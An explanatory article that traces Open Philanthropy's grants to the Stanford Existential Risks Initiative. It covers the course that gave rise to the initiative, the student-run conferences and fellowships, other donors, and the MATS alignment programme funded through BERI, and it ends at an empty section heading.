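# Open Philanthropy's grants to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative

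## How the initiative began and the first grant, December 2019

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) is a Stanford University programme of teaching, student research and conferences on threats that could end human civilisation or the human species. It is part of Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC). Stephen Luby, an infectious disease epidemiologist, and Paul Edwards, a historian of computing and climate science, founded it. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, made three main grants directly to SERI: $250,000 in December 2019, $1.5 million in January 2021 and $630,000 in November 2023, a total of $2.38 million. Other donors gave much less. Two funds had given a combined $185,000 by June 2022, according to the EA Forum wiki entry *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*.

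People use the terms "global catastrophic risk" and "existential risk" loosely. A global catastrophic risk is a threat that could do severe damage to civilisation worldwide. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord reserved "existential risk" for worse threats, those to "humanity's longterm potential", which include extinction and a collapse from which people never recover. A pandemic that killed one person in ten would be a global catastrophe, but humanity would very probably rebuild. Open Philanthropy filed its first grant under global catastrophic risks, while SERI took its name from existential risks. *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020), a report on the launch in the student newspaper The Stanford Daily, gives SERI's goal as preventing global catastrophic risks, but it describes these as dangers that could destroy civilisation or wipe out the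 species, which is close to the definition of existential risks. In the same article, Luby applied the stricter standard when he spoke of losing science, art and literacy "with no hope of recovery".

### The funder

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends some to donors, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. The partnership became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. It said the change was part of a plan to work with many more donors, and that it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It made all three SERI awards under its old name.

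Open Philanthropy usually writes that it "recommended" a grant because its staff investigate a proposal and advise for or against it. In many cases Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, then pays. Good Ventures lists the first Stanford grant in its own database, in almost the same words as Open Philanthropy, which suggests that Good Ventures paid for it, though neither organisation states outright who did.

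### Two teachers and a course on extinction

Luby grew up in Omaha, Nebraska, near an air command base that he considered especially exposed to Soviet missiles. The danger led him to think about human extinction, according to The Stanford Daily's *THINK 65 examines paths to human extinction* (2020). In medical school, this worry steered him towards infectious disease and global public health, as he explained in Stanford News' *Stanford course on human extinction and cognitive biases strikes a chord* (2020). He spent time at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and became a professor of medicine and associate dean for global health at Stanford.

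Edwards came to the subject through the history of technology. His first book was about the military origins of artificial intelligence, according to a Washington Post article reprinted in the Anchorage Daily News. By his own account, he worked mainly on the role of computers in nuclear war before turning to climate change, which he had studied for thirty years by 2020. He was also a lead author for the United Nations' climate panel. At Stanford he directed the programme in Science, Technology and Society, but he had no tenured post and relied on grants and gifts, according to *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, a 2021 profile by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors. Outside money therefore probably mattered more to his position than to Luby's.

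In the summer of 2017, Luby emailed Edwards, whom he had never met, to ask whether he would like to teach a course on preventing human extinction. Stanford had just hired Edwards, who was still in Ann Arbor, Michigan. He agreed within half an hour. The course, THINK 65, "Preventing Human Extinction", joined Stanford's Thinking Matters curriculum for first-year students and first ran in spring 2019. The teachers had expected 40 students and got almost 100. About 100 enrolled again in 2020, when the class was online because of the pandemic.

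Luby argued for putting such a course in a university, according to the Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability. He thinks governments are short-sighted, charities lack resources and companies have no incentive to protect humanity, while universities have experts in many fields and a supply of young people with new ideas. This is a reasonable case for teaching the subject, but it doesn't show whether a first-year class changes what students go on to do. The evidence on that from 2020 consists of individual students' accounts. Vinjai Vale, for instance, told Stanford News that the course had led to his interest in the technical and regulatory problems of AI.

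The course covered four threats: pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and artificial intelligence. *Preventing Human Extinction* (Edwards and Luby 2020), the syllabus for that spring, lists nineteen lectures, including two on each threat. Luby took the lectures on infectious disease, synthetic biology and AI, and Edwards took those on nuclear weapons and the environment. The AI readings ranged from a news article on autonomous weapons to chapters of Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, a popular book about machines surpassing human intelligence.

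The other eleven lectures were about how people think about such threats and what they can do about them. One covered availability bias, the habit of giving most weight to whatever comes easily to mind, which makes an unprecedented disaster easy to ignore. Another was about why rare events are hard to forecast, and a third was about whether it matters if humans die out sooner rather than later. Edwards taught "silver buckshot", his and Luby's term for using many partial measures together rather than the single "silver bullet" of hero films. A lecture near the end was about fiction, because Luby found that a story could help people imagine a nuclear winter in a way that journal articles could not.

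Each student worked on one research project over the term, which made up 60 per cent of the grade. They wrote an annotated bibliography, then an essay on a pathway to extinction and the obstacles to preventing it, and then a final paper. In 2020, one student studied a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and another studied whether a misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, could cause extinction. So the course already included, on a small scale, the kind of student research that Open Philanthropy would pay to expand. The course gave COVID-19 limited attention because neither teacher regarded it as an extinction risk.

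Luby and Edwards still teach the course each spring, now as COLLEGE 107, according to SERI's *Courses*. In 2020, two of the course's nineteen lectures were about AI. SERI's professors and postdoctoral researchers now offer three other classes, all about AI: an introduction to AI safety, an introduction to AI governance, and a course on power and agency in people's relations with machines.

### The award of $250,000

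Open Philanthropy recommended $250,000 to Stanford University in December 2019 to support student education about global catastrophic risks. The public account of this first grant is a four-sentence page, Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Global Catastrophic Risk Education*. Luby and Edwards, who taught "Preventing Human Extinction", planned to use the money to expand their activities, "including student research and a speaker series". Both were fellows at CISAC, which Open Philanthropy had supported before. The page describes the grant as part of the funder's work on global catastrophic risks. Claire Zabel was the grant investigator, the staff member responsible for looking into the proposal. She reviewed the page but did not write it, and Stanford staff also reviewed it before publication.

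In its description of the grant, Open Philanthropy did not explain why it chose Stanford, this course or this sum. It gave no budget, spending period or criteria for success, and it did not mention SERI, which was not yet public. It named the university as the recipient and focused on two teachers of a popular class.

The earlier support for CISAC had gone to biosecurity instead. Open Philanthropy (2016) recommended $643,415 for Megan Palmer, a CISAC researcher who studied how to govern biological science to prevent its misuse. Good Ventures' *Center for International Security and Cooperation — Biosecurity Research* dates that award to October 2016. Among other things, Palmer planned to study iGEM, an international genetic engineering competition, to find out what makes young scientists take safety seriously. Open Philanthropy later renewed the support with $1,625,000 over three years, and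 Zabel was again the investigator. The two grants total about $2.27 million, roughly nine times the first award to Luby and Edwards and nearly as much as all of Open Philanthropy's later direct grants to SERI.

This history makes the 2019 grant look less risky. Open Philanthropy had known the centre for three years, and $250,000 was small compared with what it had committed to one CISAC researcher. The history also makes the lack of stated reasons in 2019 more noticeable, because the 2016 page briefly explained that the funder believed Palmer's research fitted its aim of reducing the misuse of biotechnology. Open Philanthropy also made a third year of Palmer's funding depend on satisfactory progress, but published no such condition for Luby and Edwards.

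Two later documents suggest how the funder may have been thinking, though neither explains the December 2019 grant itself. In 2021 Founders Pledge recommended SERI to its own donors, crediting Open Philanthropy's background research. It valued SERI as a way of building an academic field and a "pipeline of experts", but warned that the results would be slow and hard to measure, since undergraduates may not be in a position to affect anything for many years. Founders Pledge disclosed that it had received unrelated grants from Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving has since written that formal cost-effectiveness estimates are less helpful when the final goal is hard to measure, such as reducing the chance of catastrophe, and that in those cases it relies more on intermediate goals and qualitative comparison. A grant for student education fits that description well.

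### Who approached whom

The best evidence on how the money came about is Luby's recollection to The Stanford Daily in May 2020. He said the course had drawn surprising interest in its first year. Then somebody from the effective altruism movement, "maybe Kuhan", got in touch with the two teachers, and Open Philanthropy contacted Luby. The conversation turned to helping students who wanted to take catastrophic risks seriously. The movement uses evidence and reasoning to look for the ways of doing the most good, often through choice of career. Kuhan Jeyapragasan was a Stanford student in mathematics and computer science and president of the campus effective altruism group.

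On this account, the funder approached Luby first. This must have happened between the first run of the course in spring 2019 and the award that December. Jeyapragasan was also becoming much more active during those months. He later told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity within the movement, that a grant through the Centre for Effective Altruism had paid him from September 2019 to spend 20 hours a week organising the Stanford group.

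Two days after publication, the Daily amended its article to say that he "did not link Luby and Edwards to Open Philanthropy funding" and that he had helped to design SERI together with others. The original version seems to have reported that he did make the link. Who first told Open Philanthropy about the course remains unknown. Luby's "maybe" shows that he was unsure which student had written to him, and Open Philanthropy has not published its own account.

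### The launch and the first summer

SERI launched on 15 May 2020, five months after the grant. It was an alliance of CISAC, Stanford Global Health, the local effective altruism community and Edwards's programme in Science, Technology and Society. Around 20 undergraduates took part, some of them former THINK 65 students. The course also led to a new track in Edwards's programme, "Catastrophic Risks and Solutions", whose wider scope included disasters that would threaten many people but not the species, such as a large Bay Area earthquake.

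According to a later Washington Post article, reprinted by the Anchorage Daily News, Open Philanthropy awarded Luby and Edwards more than $1.5 million "to launch" the initiative. The total was correct by the time the article appeared, but only the first $250,000 came before the launch. The $1.5 million grant, which appears in Good Ventures' *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative — Global Catastrophic Risk Education*, came eight months after the launch, when SERI had already completed a summer of student research.

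That summer programme was SERI's first project. It ran remotely for ten weeks, from 22 June to 28 August 2020, and offered undergraduates $7,500 stipends to work with a mentor on a question of their own. The Stanford Daily reported that Open Philanthropy would fund between 10 and 20 projects, so the stipends would have cost between $75,000 and $150,000. If the December grant covered them all, they would have used 30 to 60 per cent of it and left $100,000 to $175,000 for the speaker series and everything else. The grant probably did cover them all, since no other direct Open Philanthropy award to SERI from before that summer is on record, but neither organisation has published a breakdown.

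There were more applicants than places. Jeyapragasan described scores of detailed applications, with climate change the most common topic, and the Daily reported that accepting them all would have taken millions of dollars. That figure looks too high, because even $1 million would have paid for 133 projects at $7,500 each, and spending "millions" would have required several hundred applicants rather than scores.

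Founders Pledge gave two examples of past projects in its 2021 profile. They almost certainly date from this first summer, because it was the only one SERI had completed by then. One studied the "nuclear hotline", a direct line that lets the leaders of nuclear powers talk in a crisis. The other tried to forecast the speed of an AI "takeoff", meaning how quickly AI systems might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Governments and researchers would have time to notice and correct problems if takeoff took years, but almost none if it took days.

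In written advice to applicants for a later summer, SERI explained what it wanted from these ten-week undergraduate projects. A successful project had to lower, "perhaps very slightly", the chance of extinction, of permanent collapse or of some other lasting loss of humanity's potential. For example, SERI considered a study of what climate models imply about the worst outcomes of solar geoengineering, the deliberate reflection of sunlight to cool the planet, to be within scope, but not a study of how climate change affects health in California. It also advised against asking which government policies would best reduce the risk of pandemics, because nobody could answer that in ten weeks.

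## The two-year grant of January 2021 and the first conferences

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports effective altruism groups, reported in its review of 2020 that over 250 Stanford students had applied for 20 places in SERI's first summer programme. Stipends for all the applicants would have cost about $1.9 million, so The Stanford Daily's "millions of dollars" was close. The next grant, made that winter, was six times the size of the first.

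Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1.5 million over two years. Good Ventures dates the award to January 2021 and lists SERI as the recipient, whereas the 2019 grant had gone to "Stanford University". The stated aim was still to educate students about global catastrophic risks, and Claire Zabel was again the investigator.

In 2019, Luby and Edwards planned to spend the money on student research and a speaker series, among other things. The 2021 write-up adds student fellowships, career development opportunities and faculty support. The fellowships were new mainly in name, since SERI had already paid students to do research in the summer of 2020. Career development is a more significant addition, because it suggests that Open Philanthropy cared about what students did after Stanford as well as what they learned there. "Faculty support" probably included at least some of Edwards's salary,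 since he had no tenured post, but the write-up doesn't mention salaries.

The three-sentence description of the grant includes no budget, no targets such as a number of students to reach, and no reason for the renewal except that it "follows our December 2019 support". Open Philanthropy may have been impressed by the 250 applications for 20 places, which would be a sensible reason to give more, but this is a guess. The demand wouldn't explain the size of the grant by itself, because another 20 summer stipends at $7,500 would have cost $150,000, a fifth of one year's funding.

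### Who did the work

Both write-ups present Luby and Edwards as the people who would use the funds, but students did most of the organising, according to Kuhan Jeyapragasan, the student organiser who had helped to design SERI. In *Lessons from Running Stanford EA and SERI*, published in August 2021, he wrote that members of Stanford EA, the campus effective altruism group, had started and run most of SERI's programmes. He wrote that he and other student organisers ran the first conference and that year's summer internships "almost exclusively" by themselves, but that SERI could not have started without its faculty directors and Open Philanthropy's support.

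The two professors seem to have provided the course, the link to CISAC and the standing to receive a large grant, while students did most of the work. CEA also credited Stanford EA members with helping to develop the 2020 summer programme. But both accounts come from within the effective altruism movement, and CEA was paying Jeyapragasan to organise the Stanford group, so they may understate what the faculty did.

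The arrangement depended heavily on a few people. Jeyapragasan estimated that he spent around 40 hours a week on effective altruism while finishing a master's degree, although this included reading and socialising as well as organising. His CEA grant had been for 20 hours. He thought he could have done the most valuable work in 10 to 20 hours, but that the extra time had produced many of the group's ideas and drawn in other organisers. Student organisers also leave when they graduate, and he warned that many successful groups, including Stanford's, had collapsed or nearly collapsed after losing theirs. He advised others to find successors who could keep a group going for at least three years, which is longer than the two-year term of the 2021 grant.

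In his post, Jeyapragasan also credited the student group Stanford EA with taking about ten people from little knowledge of effective altruism to being "super dedicated" to careers guided by it, and with helping five or more who were already committed. He gave no separate count for SERI. The figures are an organiser's own estimate of his influence on people he knew, many of them close friends.

A year later, in 2022, he was more critical of his approach. He told 80,000 Hours that he had tried to make Stanford EA a "factory of impact", with very big programmes and as much outreach as possible, and that this had probably meant doing less for its most committed members. He suspected that most of the good would come from people who thought hard about the problems, and that he should have put more effort into helping them. He was talking about Stanford EA, but the same students were running SERI's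 large events, so the criticism probably applies to those events too.

### Reading groups and speakers

In 2021, Founders Pledge listed four SERI reading groups, on existential risks and the social sciences, an introduction to the safety of transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution), biosecurity, and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. All four appear to have grown out of Stanford EA. Graduates of its introductory course started the AI safety group, and its board members wrote the syllabus for the social science group. The biosecurity group came out of an online social event with effective altruists at Cambridge University, as Jeyapragasan explained in *Stanford EA has Grown During the Pandemic; Your Group Can Too*.

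The pandemic made these groups less campus-based than the grant's purpose might suggest. Stanford EA opened its spring 2020 *Precipice* group to anyone, and over half of the participants came from outside the university. Attendance fell over the weeks, and Jeyapragasan thought a group of only Stanford students would have become too small to continue. Opening the group was a cheap way to reach more people, but it also means that some people who benefited from a Stanford education programme never studied at Stanford.

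Both grants were intended partly to fund a speaker series. In 2020, SERI planned to invite mentors from the summer programme and Stanford professors who worked on subjects such as climate change. A different series, on careers in US policy, has the fullest public description. SERI ran it online in the summer of 2021 with effective altruists based in Washington. The announcement, *US Policy Careers Speaker Series Summer 2021* (2021), said there would be more than a dozen speakers but named none. SERI did not record the talks, so that the speakers could talk freely.

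At each session, two or three people each spent 10 to 15 minutes describing their careers and giving advice, then took questions. The planned topics were the White House and executive branch, Congress, think tanks, graduate school, political campaigns and policy journalism. Most speakers had a background in technology policy, especially biosecurity and AI. An attendee later published notes, *Takeaways on US Policy Careers (Part 1)*, which left out identifying details and mixed in information from other sources. SERI repeated the series between 14 July and 22 August 2022, dropping campaigns and journalism and adding a session on policy fellowships and job openings.

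This is the clearest example of the "career development opportunities" in the 2021 write-up, although neither SERI nor Open Philanthropy has said that the grant paid for it. A student who attended every session could learn a lot about how to get a job in the part of government that deals with pandemics or nuclear war, but little about the threats themselves.

### Two online conferences

SERI held its first conference on 17 and 18 April 2021, three months after the award, though the 2021 write-up doesn't mention conferences. Jeyapragasan said the idea came from his habit of brainstorming projects. The event was online and free, and the application took about five minutes. More than 1,000 people from over 50 countries attended.

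*Apply to the Stanford Existential Risks Conference* advertised speakers including the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, Ord, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. It also listed Rose Gottemoeller, a former deputy secretary general of NATO who had negotiated New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons.

SERI used *What Questions Should We Ask Speakers at the Stanford Existential Risks Conference?* to ask the public for questions to put to some of the guests. Those guests included Helen Toner, director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of two organisations that work on existential risk. Luby joined a panel on teaching longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a moral priority. The other panellists, the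 philosophers Hilary Greaves and Shelly Kagan and the biologist Kevin Esvelt, had all taught related courses at other universities.

One aim of the conference was to introduce people to possible mentors, employers and funders. The guests included Ajeya Cotra, a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, and Natalie Cargill, the head of Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors. Students who wanted to enter the field may have benefited more from access to these people than from the talks.

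Founders Pledge took the list of participants as evidence of SERI's "convening power". The list is good evidence that a new, largely student-run programme could get well-known people to take part in a weekend event. But several of them needed little persuading. Gottemoeller was already a lecturer at Stanford, and Ord, Christiano and Cotra worked on existential risk or for organisations that funded such work. The attendance figure is harder to interpret, because a free online event during the pandemic was unusually easy to join and the 1,000 attendees could include many who watched only one talk.

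The second conference, on 26 and 27 February 2022, was also online and free. The advertised speakers were Russell; William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism; and Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire and a major donor to work on existential risk. His exchange, FTX, collapsed that November.

SERI aimed the 2022 event mainly at faculty, graduate students and professionals. It reserved some places for others, such as undergraduates, who could show they already knew the subject well. In 2021 SERI had invited a broader group and singled out students highly motivated to work on existential risks. The change might have improved conversations between specialists, but it moved the conference further from the student education the grant was meant to support. SERI counted both events as part of an annual series and called its April 2023 meeting the third.

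### Copies of *The Precipice*

Open Philanthropy also agreed to reimburse SERI up to $24,000 for copies of *The Precipice* to give to attendees of the conference. Good Ventures describes the same grant in nearly the same words but gives the amount as $9,931. Open Philanthropy had already funded CEA in January 2020 to promote the book.

The simplest explanation is that $24,000 was a limit and $9,931 was the final bill. A funder that reimburses a purchase usually sets a maximum and then pays the total on the receipts, and $9,931 looks like such a total. Both amounts are also plausible given SERI's offer in 2021 to post a free copy to any attendee who wanted one. The limit would have allowed $24 for each of 1,000 people. If a book and its postage cost $20, $24,000 would have covered 1,200 copies and $9,931 about 500. Half the attendees might well have declined because they already owned the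 book or lived somewhere SERI could not easily post to.

Alternatively, Good Ventures may have paid only part of the cost, or $9,931 may have been the first of several claims. The write-up refers to "the Stanford Existential Risks Conference" as if there were only one, which fits 2021, but SERI also promised free copies to people it accepted in 2022, and it's unclear who paid for those. The sums are tiny next to $1.5 million, but they show that the amount Open Philanthropy announces for a grant may differ from the amount someone eventually pays.

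### Founders Pledge's recommendation

Founders Pledge published its profile of SERI after the first conference, when SERI was about a year old. It made a much fuller case for SERI than Open Philanthropy had. It argued that few organisations worked on existential risk, that a donor could have an outsized effect on one that was still small, and that Stanford and CISAC gave SERI credibility and access to able people. It also hoped that SERI would lead some students to spend all or part of their careers on these risks, and that a few would become leading researchers or policymakers.

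To support its confidence in CISAC, Open Philanthropy pointed out that Colin Kahl, a recent co-director, had become a senior official at the US Defense Department, and that Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, had begun her career with a CISAC fellowship. These examples show that people from the centre reach powerful positions, but neither Kahl nor Rice got there through SERI, and a CISAC fellowship is very different from an undergraduate reading group.

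Founders Pledge saw two further benefits. One was that a successful programme at Stanford might encourage others elsewhere, because administrators at leading universities watch each other. Some early evidence supported this. Jeyapragasan wrote in August 2021 that SERI had inspired a similar initiative at Cambridge and another about to start at Harvard and MIT. He attributed at least one new initiative to the decision to open Stanford's programmes to the world, so imitation may have spread more through student organisers than through administrators.

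The other benefit concerned incentives within universities. Greaves had observed that academics in her discipline tend to see very applied work as easy, so doctoral students put it off until later in their careers. A prestigious fellowship at Stanford could make it easier for them to start sooner. This argument supports funding postdoctoral researchers much more than it supports funding the undergraduate programmes that made up most of SERI's work at the time.

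Founders Pledge asked donors to fill two funding gaps. One was a postdoctoral post, for which CISAC wanted about $100,000 a year. The researcher would study existential risks and teach one or two undergraduate courses. The other was part of Edwards's salary, which required another $100,000 a year. The total of $200,000 a year was more than a quarter of Open Philanthropy's annual support. Since the profile came out after the January 2021 grant, the "faculty support" in that grant evidently did not cover all of Edwards's pay. Neither organisation has said why, but Open Philanthropy may have wanted most of its money to go to students, or may have preferred not to be the only funder of a co-director's job.

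Founders Pledge warned in the profile that results would be slow and hard to measure, and that SERI might be only one of many influences on a student's career. The second problem is harder. It would eventually be clear which former students work on existential risks, but many of them were interested in the subject before they applied, and some would have ended up working on it anyway. Founders Pledge called it "plausible" that SERI could change careers, citing its "experience over the last 2 years". SERI had not existed for that long, and the profile doesn't explain what the experience was.

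Founders Pledge's recommendation was not independent of Open Philanthropy. Founders Pledge called Open Philanthropy its research partner, and had used its research and received its grants. It cited Open Philanthropy's recommendation as a reason to support SERI, and Open Philanthropy's funding as a reason to trust SERI. This doesn't make Founders Pledge's recommendation wrong, and Founders Pledge was right to disclose the grants. But a donor who wanted to check Open Philanthropy's judgement would have learned little from the recommendation. Founders Pledge praised Open Philanthropy for publishing its findings, yet Open Philanthropy had published only a few sentences about each SERI grant.

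## Summer fellowships and alignment training funded through a Berkeley charity

Open Philanthropy also funded two SERI programmes, the summer research fellowship and the ML Alignment Theory Scholars programme (MATS), without sending the money to Stanford. MATS trains people in AI alignment, which is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Most of the money went to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity independent of SERI and of any university.

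### Why a Stanford programme would use an outside charity

BERI gives free services to university groups that work on existential risk. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, founded it in 2017, and Sawyer Bernath has run it since 2020, according to the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*.

BERI's main selling point is speed. Bernath (2022), in *Should there be a BERI for animal welfare or global poverty?*, wrote that BERI helps researchers by, for example, hiring an assistant for a month at two days' notice, paying contractors abroad, or buying from a supplier that the university doesn't use. In *BERI is seeking new trial collaborators*, the charity described such help as "difficult or impossible to obtain through normal university channels". Open Philanthropy used the same phrase when it gave BERI $70,000 to take on more university groups.

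In January 2022 BERI asked 58 people at its 14 university collaborations how much difference it had made. The 28 who replied estimated that 35 per cent of the projects it had helped would not have happened otherwise, and that another 54 per cent would have taken more time or effort. These figures probably overstate BERI's impact, because BERI ran the survey itself, about half the recipients didn't answer, and those who did were judging a free service they might want to keep. BERI published no separate figures for SERI.

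Before SERI existed, probably in January 2020, Open Philanthropy gave BERI $150,000 in general support to help it set up new collaborations. Claire Zabel, who also handled the early SERI grants, investigated the grant. BERI invited more university groups to apply in May 2020 and began a trial collaboration with SERI in August, three months after SERI's launch. In 2021, SERI became the first trial group that BERI promoted to full collaborator.

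Neither Open Philanthropy nor BERI has explained why the fellowship stipends in particular went through BERI. The most likely reason is that many fellows were not Stanford students. A university can easily pay its own undergraduates, but paying dozens of people enrolled elsewhere, some of them abroad, is the kind of task BERI exists to take over.

### The summer fellowships of 2021 and 2022

Open Philanthropy recommended $210,000 to BERI for stipends in SERI's summer research fellowship. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI Summer Fellowship* dates the award to May 2021, but Open Philanthropy later called it "March 2021 support", and Good Ventures copied that date into its entry for the following year's grant. Perhaps Open Philanthropy approved the grant in March and Good Ventures paid it in May. March fits the recruitment schedule better, since SERI advertised the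 programme on 16 April with a deadline five days later and presumably wanted to know by then that it could pay people.

About 70 people took part in the programme in 2021, according to *Lessons from Running Stanford EA and SERI*, compared with 20 places the summer before. Kuhan Jeyapragasan, the student organiser, wrote that SERI was running "a large majority" of the world's internships on existential risk and longtermism that year, partly because the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, could not run its own.

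The $210,000 grant was too small to pay 70 people the $7,500 stipend that The Stanford Daily reported for 2020, which would have cost $525,000. It would have covered 28 stipends at that rate, or $3,000 each for all 70 people. These figures are only illustrative, because SERI has not published a budget for the programme and the 2021 stipend may have been different.

Other money could easily have filled the $315,000 gap. The $1.5 million grant of January 2021 was partly for student fellowships, and other donors were also supporting SERI by then. Perhaps Stanford paid its own undergraduates and BERI paid everyone else. Stipends may also have been lower than the $750 a week SERI paid in 2020. A similar Swiss programme received $34,064 that spring for up to ten students over six weeks, or about $570 a week each. But even at that rate, ten weeks for 70 people would have cost almost $400,000, so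 the grant was probably not meant to cover everyone.

As in 2020, fellows worked with mentors on ten-week projects of their own. The EA Forum wiki entry on SERI lists posts from August to November 2021, some of which probably came from these projects. The list includes a four-part series on compute, the processing power that developers use to train AI systems, and its role in forecasting and governing AI. Other posts covered nuclear espionage and AI governance, how economists could help prevent pandemics, and whether people could get around biological safeguards by disguising genetic sequences. The title of the last post includes the answer "Probably not (yet)". Most of the listed posts are about AI or pandemics, whereas climate change was the most common topic among applicants in 2020.

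In June 2022 Open Philanthropy gave BERI a further $400,000 for the fellowship, nearly twice the 2021 grant. According to Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI Summer Fellowships (2022)*, the programme aimed "to match promising students with mentors" in existential risk reduction. The 2021 grant was for stipends alone, while this one was for BERI's collaboration with SERI on the whole programme, so it may also have paid for staff, housing or events. It would have covered 53 stipends at $7,500 each. SERI had announced the fellowship on 1 April, two months before the award.

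The fellowship appears to have ended after that summer. The June 2022 award is the last on record, and the fellowship menu on SERI's website lists only the projects of 2020 and 2021. The menu is weak evidence by itself because it also omits 2022, when the programme ran. SERI gives no reason on its website for stopping.

### Other donors

Open Philanthropy did not want to be SERI's only major funder, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's grant report *May 2021* (2021). The fund, which is part of the effective altruism movement, gave SERI $60,000 through BERI to pay for a year of stipends and support for researchers, small grants to graduate students, a spring conference, future courses at Stanford, and miscellaneous costs that included BERI's operations.

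Ozzie Gooen, who wrote up the grant, called it "a fairly easy bet". He had contacted a few people close to the Stanford community, who gave glowing reviews, but this was a fairly weak check because people close to a group tend to like it. He also acknowledged that if his fund simply trusted Open Philanthropy's choice of whom to support, diversifying SERI's funding would add another source of money but not another independent judgement of its work.

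Larger sums came from Jaan Tallinn, a guest at SERI's first conference, and Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur. Both used a process organised by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Six recommenders estimate how valuable each additional dollar would be to each applicant, and the funders decide how far to trust each recommender. Software then simulates different ways of dividing the money, and the funders make the final adjustments. The method favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about, so a funded project may not have had the approval of all six.

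In the second half of 2020, Tallinn was to give $69,000 and McCaleb $56,000 to Stanford University as general support for SERI, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020). The fund's next announcement, *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021), lists $333,000 from Tallinn and $14,000 from McCaleb for the "BERI-SERI Collaboration", payable to BERI. The fund warned in both rounds that some grants might fall through for practical reasons.

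If all the grants went ahead, these donors gave $532,000 in total. The EA Forum wiki entry gives $185,000, but it leaves out the 2021 round. Over the same period, Open Philanthropy awarded SERI and its summer fellowship $1.96 million, so the other donors provided about a fifth of the combined total.

SERI had more donors by the end of 2021, but they were linked and drew on a small circle of advisers. Oliver Habryka was a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund and a recommender in both of the other rounds. Tallinn also gave the Long-Term Future Fund $675,000 that year.

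### MATS under SERI's name

MATS began as a two-month programme in which students would research AI alignment under a mentor. Open Philanthropy gave BERI $195,000 for it in November 2021. The programme's design was close to that of SERI's summer fellowship, but it covered a single subject. One of its founders, Ryan Kidd, had a doctorate in physics and had done alignment research for SERI, according to MATS, which he now leads.

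In April 2022, Open Philanthropy awarded about $1 million for the second MATS cohort, which added talks, workshops and contact with alignment researchers in Berkeley. It split the funding for the third cohort that November between BERI and another non-profit, AI Safety Support. It did the same for the fourth cohort in June 2023, but gave BERI much less than AI Safety Support. In 2022 alone, Open Philanthropy committed about $4.6 million to MATS, more than eleven times what it gave the general summer fellowship.

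| Award date | Amount | Recipient | Cohort | Partner named in the write-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | $195,000 | BERI | First | SERI |
| April 2022 | $1,008,127 | BERI | Second | SERI |
| November 2022 | $2,047,268 | BERI | Third | SERI |
| November 2022 | $1,538,000 | AI Safety Support | Third | SERI |
| June 2023 | $428,942 | BERI | Fourth | SERI |
| June 2023 | $1,240,840 | AI Safety Support | Fourth | SERI |
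| November 2023 | $2,641,368 | BERI | Not stated | AI Safety Support |
| June 2024 | $3,382,029 | MATS Research | Sixth and seventh | None |

MATS seems to have separated from SERI in the second half of 2023. Organisers were still advertising jobs at "SERI MATS" in late May, and Open Philanthropy called it SERI's programme when describing the June grants. For the November grants, Open Philanthropy called MATS a collaboration between BERI and AI Safety Support and did not mention SERI. It also changed the programme's name slightly, to "ML Alignment & Theory Scholars", and added interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models) and governance to its subjects.

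Open Philanthropy gave no reason for the change. The most plausible one is that MATS had few remaining ties to Stanford. It brought its scholars together with researchers in Berkeley, it covered only AI, and two outside charities handled its grants. Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* shows that by June 2024 MATS had its own organisation to receive the money. This looks more like a growing programme becoming independent than a falling-out, though the grant record doesn't include either side's account of the split. In 2026 MATS described itself as an independent programme and had added security to its subjects.

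### Whether the MATS money was support for SERI

Open Philanthropy's three direct grants to SERI total $2.38 million, or $2.99 million with the two fellowship grants. The six MATS entries that name SERI add up to $6,458,177. Including them would more than triple the total, to about $9.45 million.

There is a reasonable case for counting the MATS grants as support for SERI. Open Philanthropy repeatedly called MATS "SERI's" programme, and it was in a good position to know whose programme it was funding. The SERI name presumably helped MATS recruit scholars and mentors before it had a reputation of its own. BERI's handling of the money doesn't rule this out, because BERI also handled the fellowship grants, which clearly paid for SERI's work.

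The MATS grants, however, had a different purpose. Open Philanthropy gave the direct grants to educate students about a range of catastrophic risks, but it filed nearly all the SERI-era MATS grants under risks from advanced AI. None of the MATS write-ups mentions Luby, Edwards, CISAC or Stanford students. The funding continued after SERI's name disappeared, and the November 2023 award was about $970,000 larger than the combined June awards. This suggests that Open Philanthropy had been paying for MATS itself and that the link to Stanford mattered little to its decision.

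The second case is stronger for most of the money. The first $195,000 could fairly be included, since it paid for a small student research programme much like the one SERI already ran. The later millions are better evidence of what grew out of SERI than of what SERI had to spend. MATS should count as a result of Open Philanthropy's early support for SERI, perhaps the most important one, but adding $6.5 million to the total spent on the Stanford initiative would badly inflate it.

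## The 2023 general support gift, public criticism and SERI since

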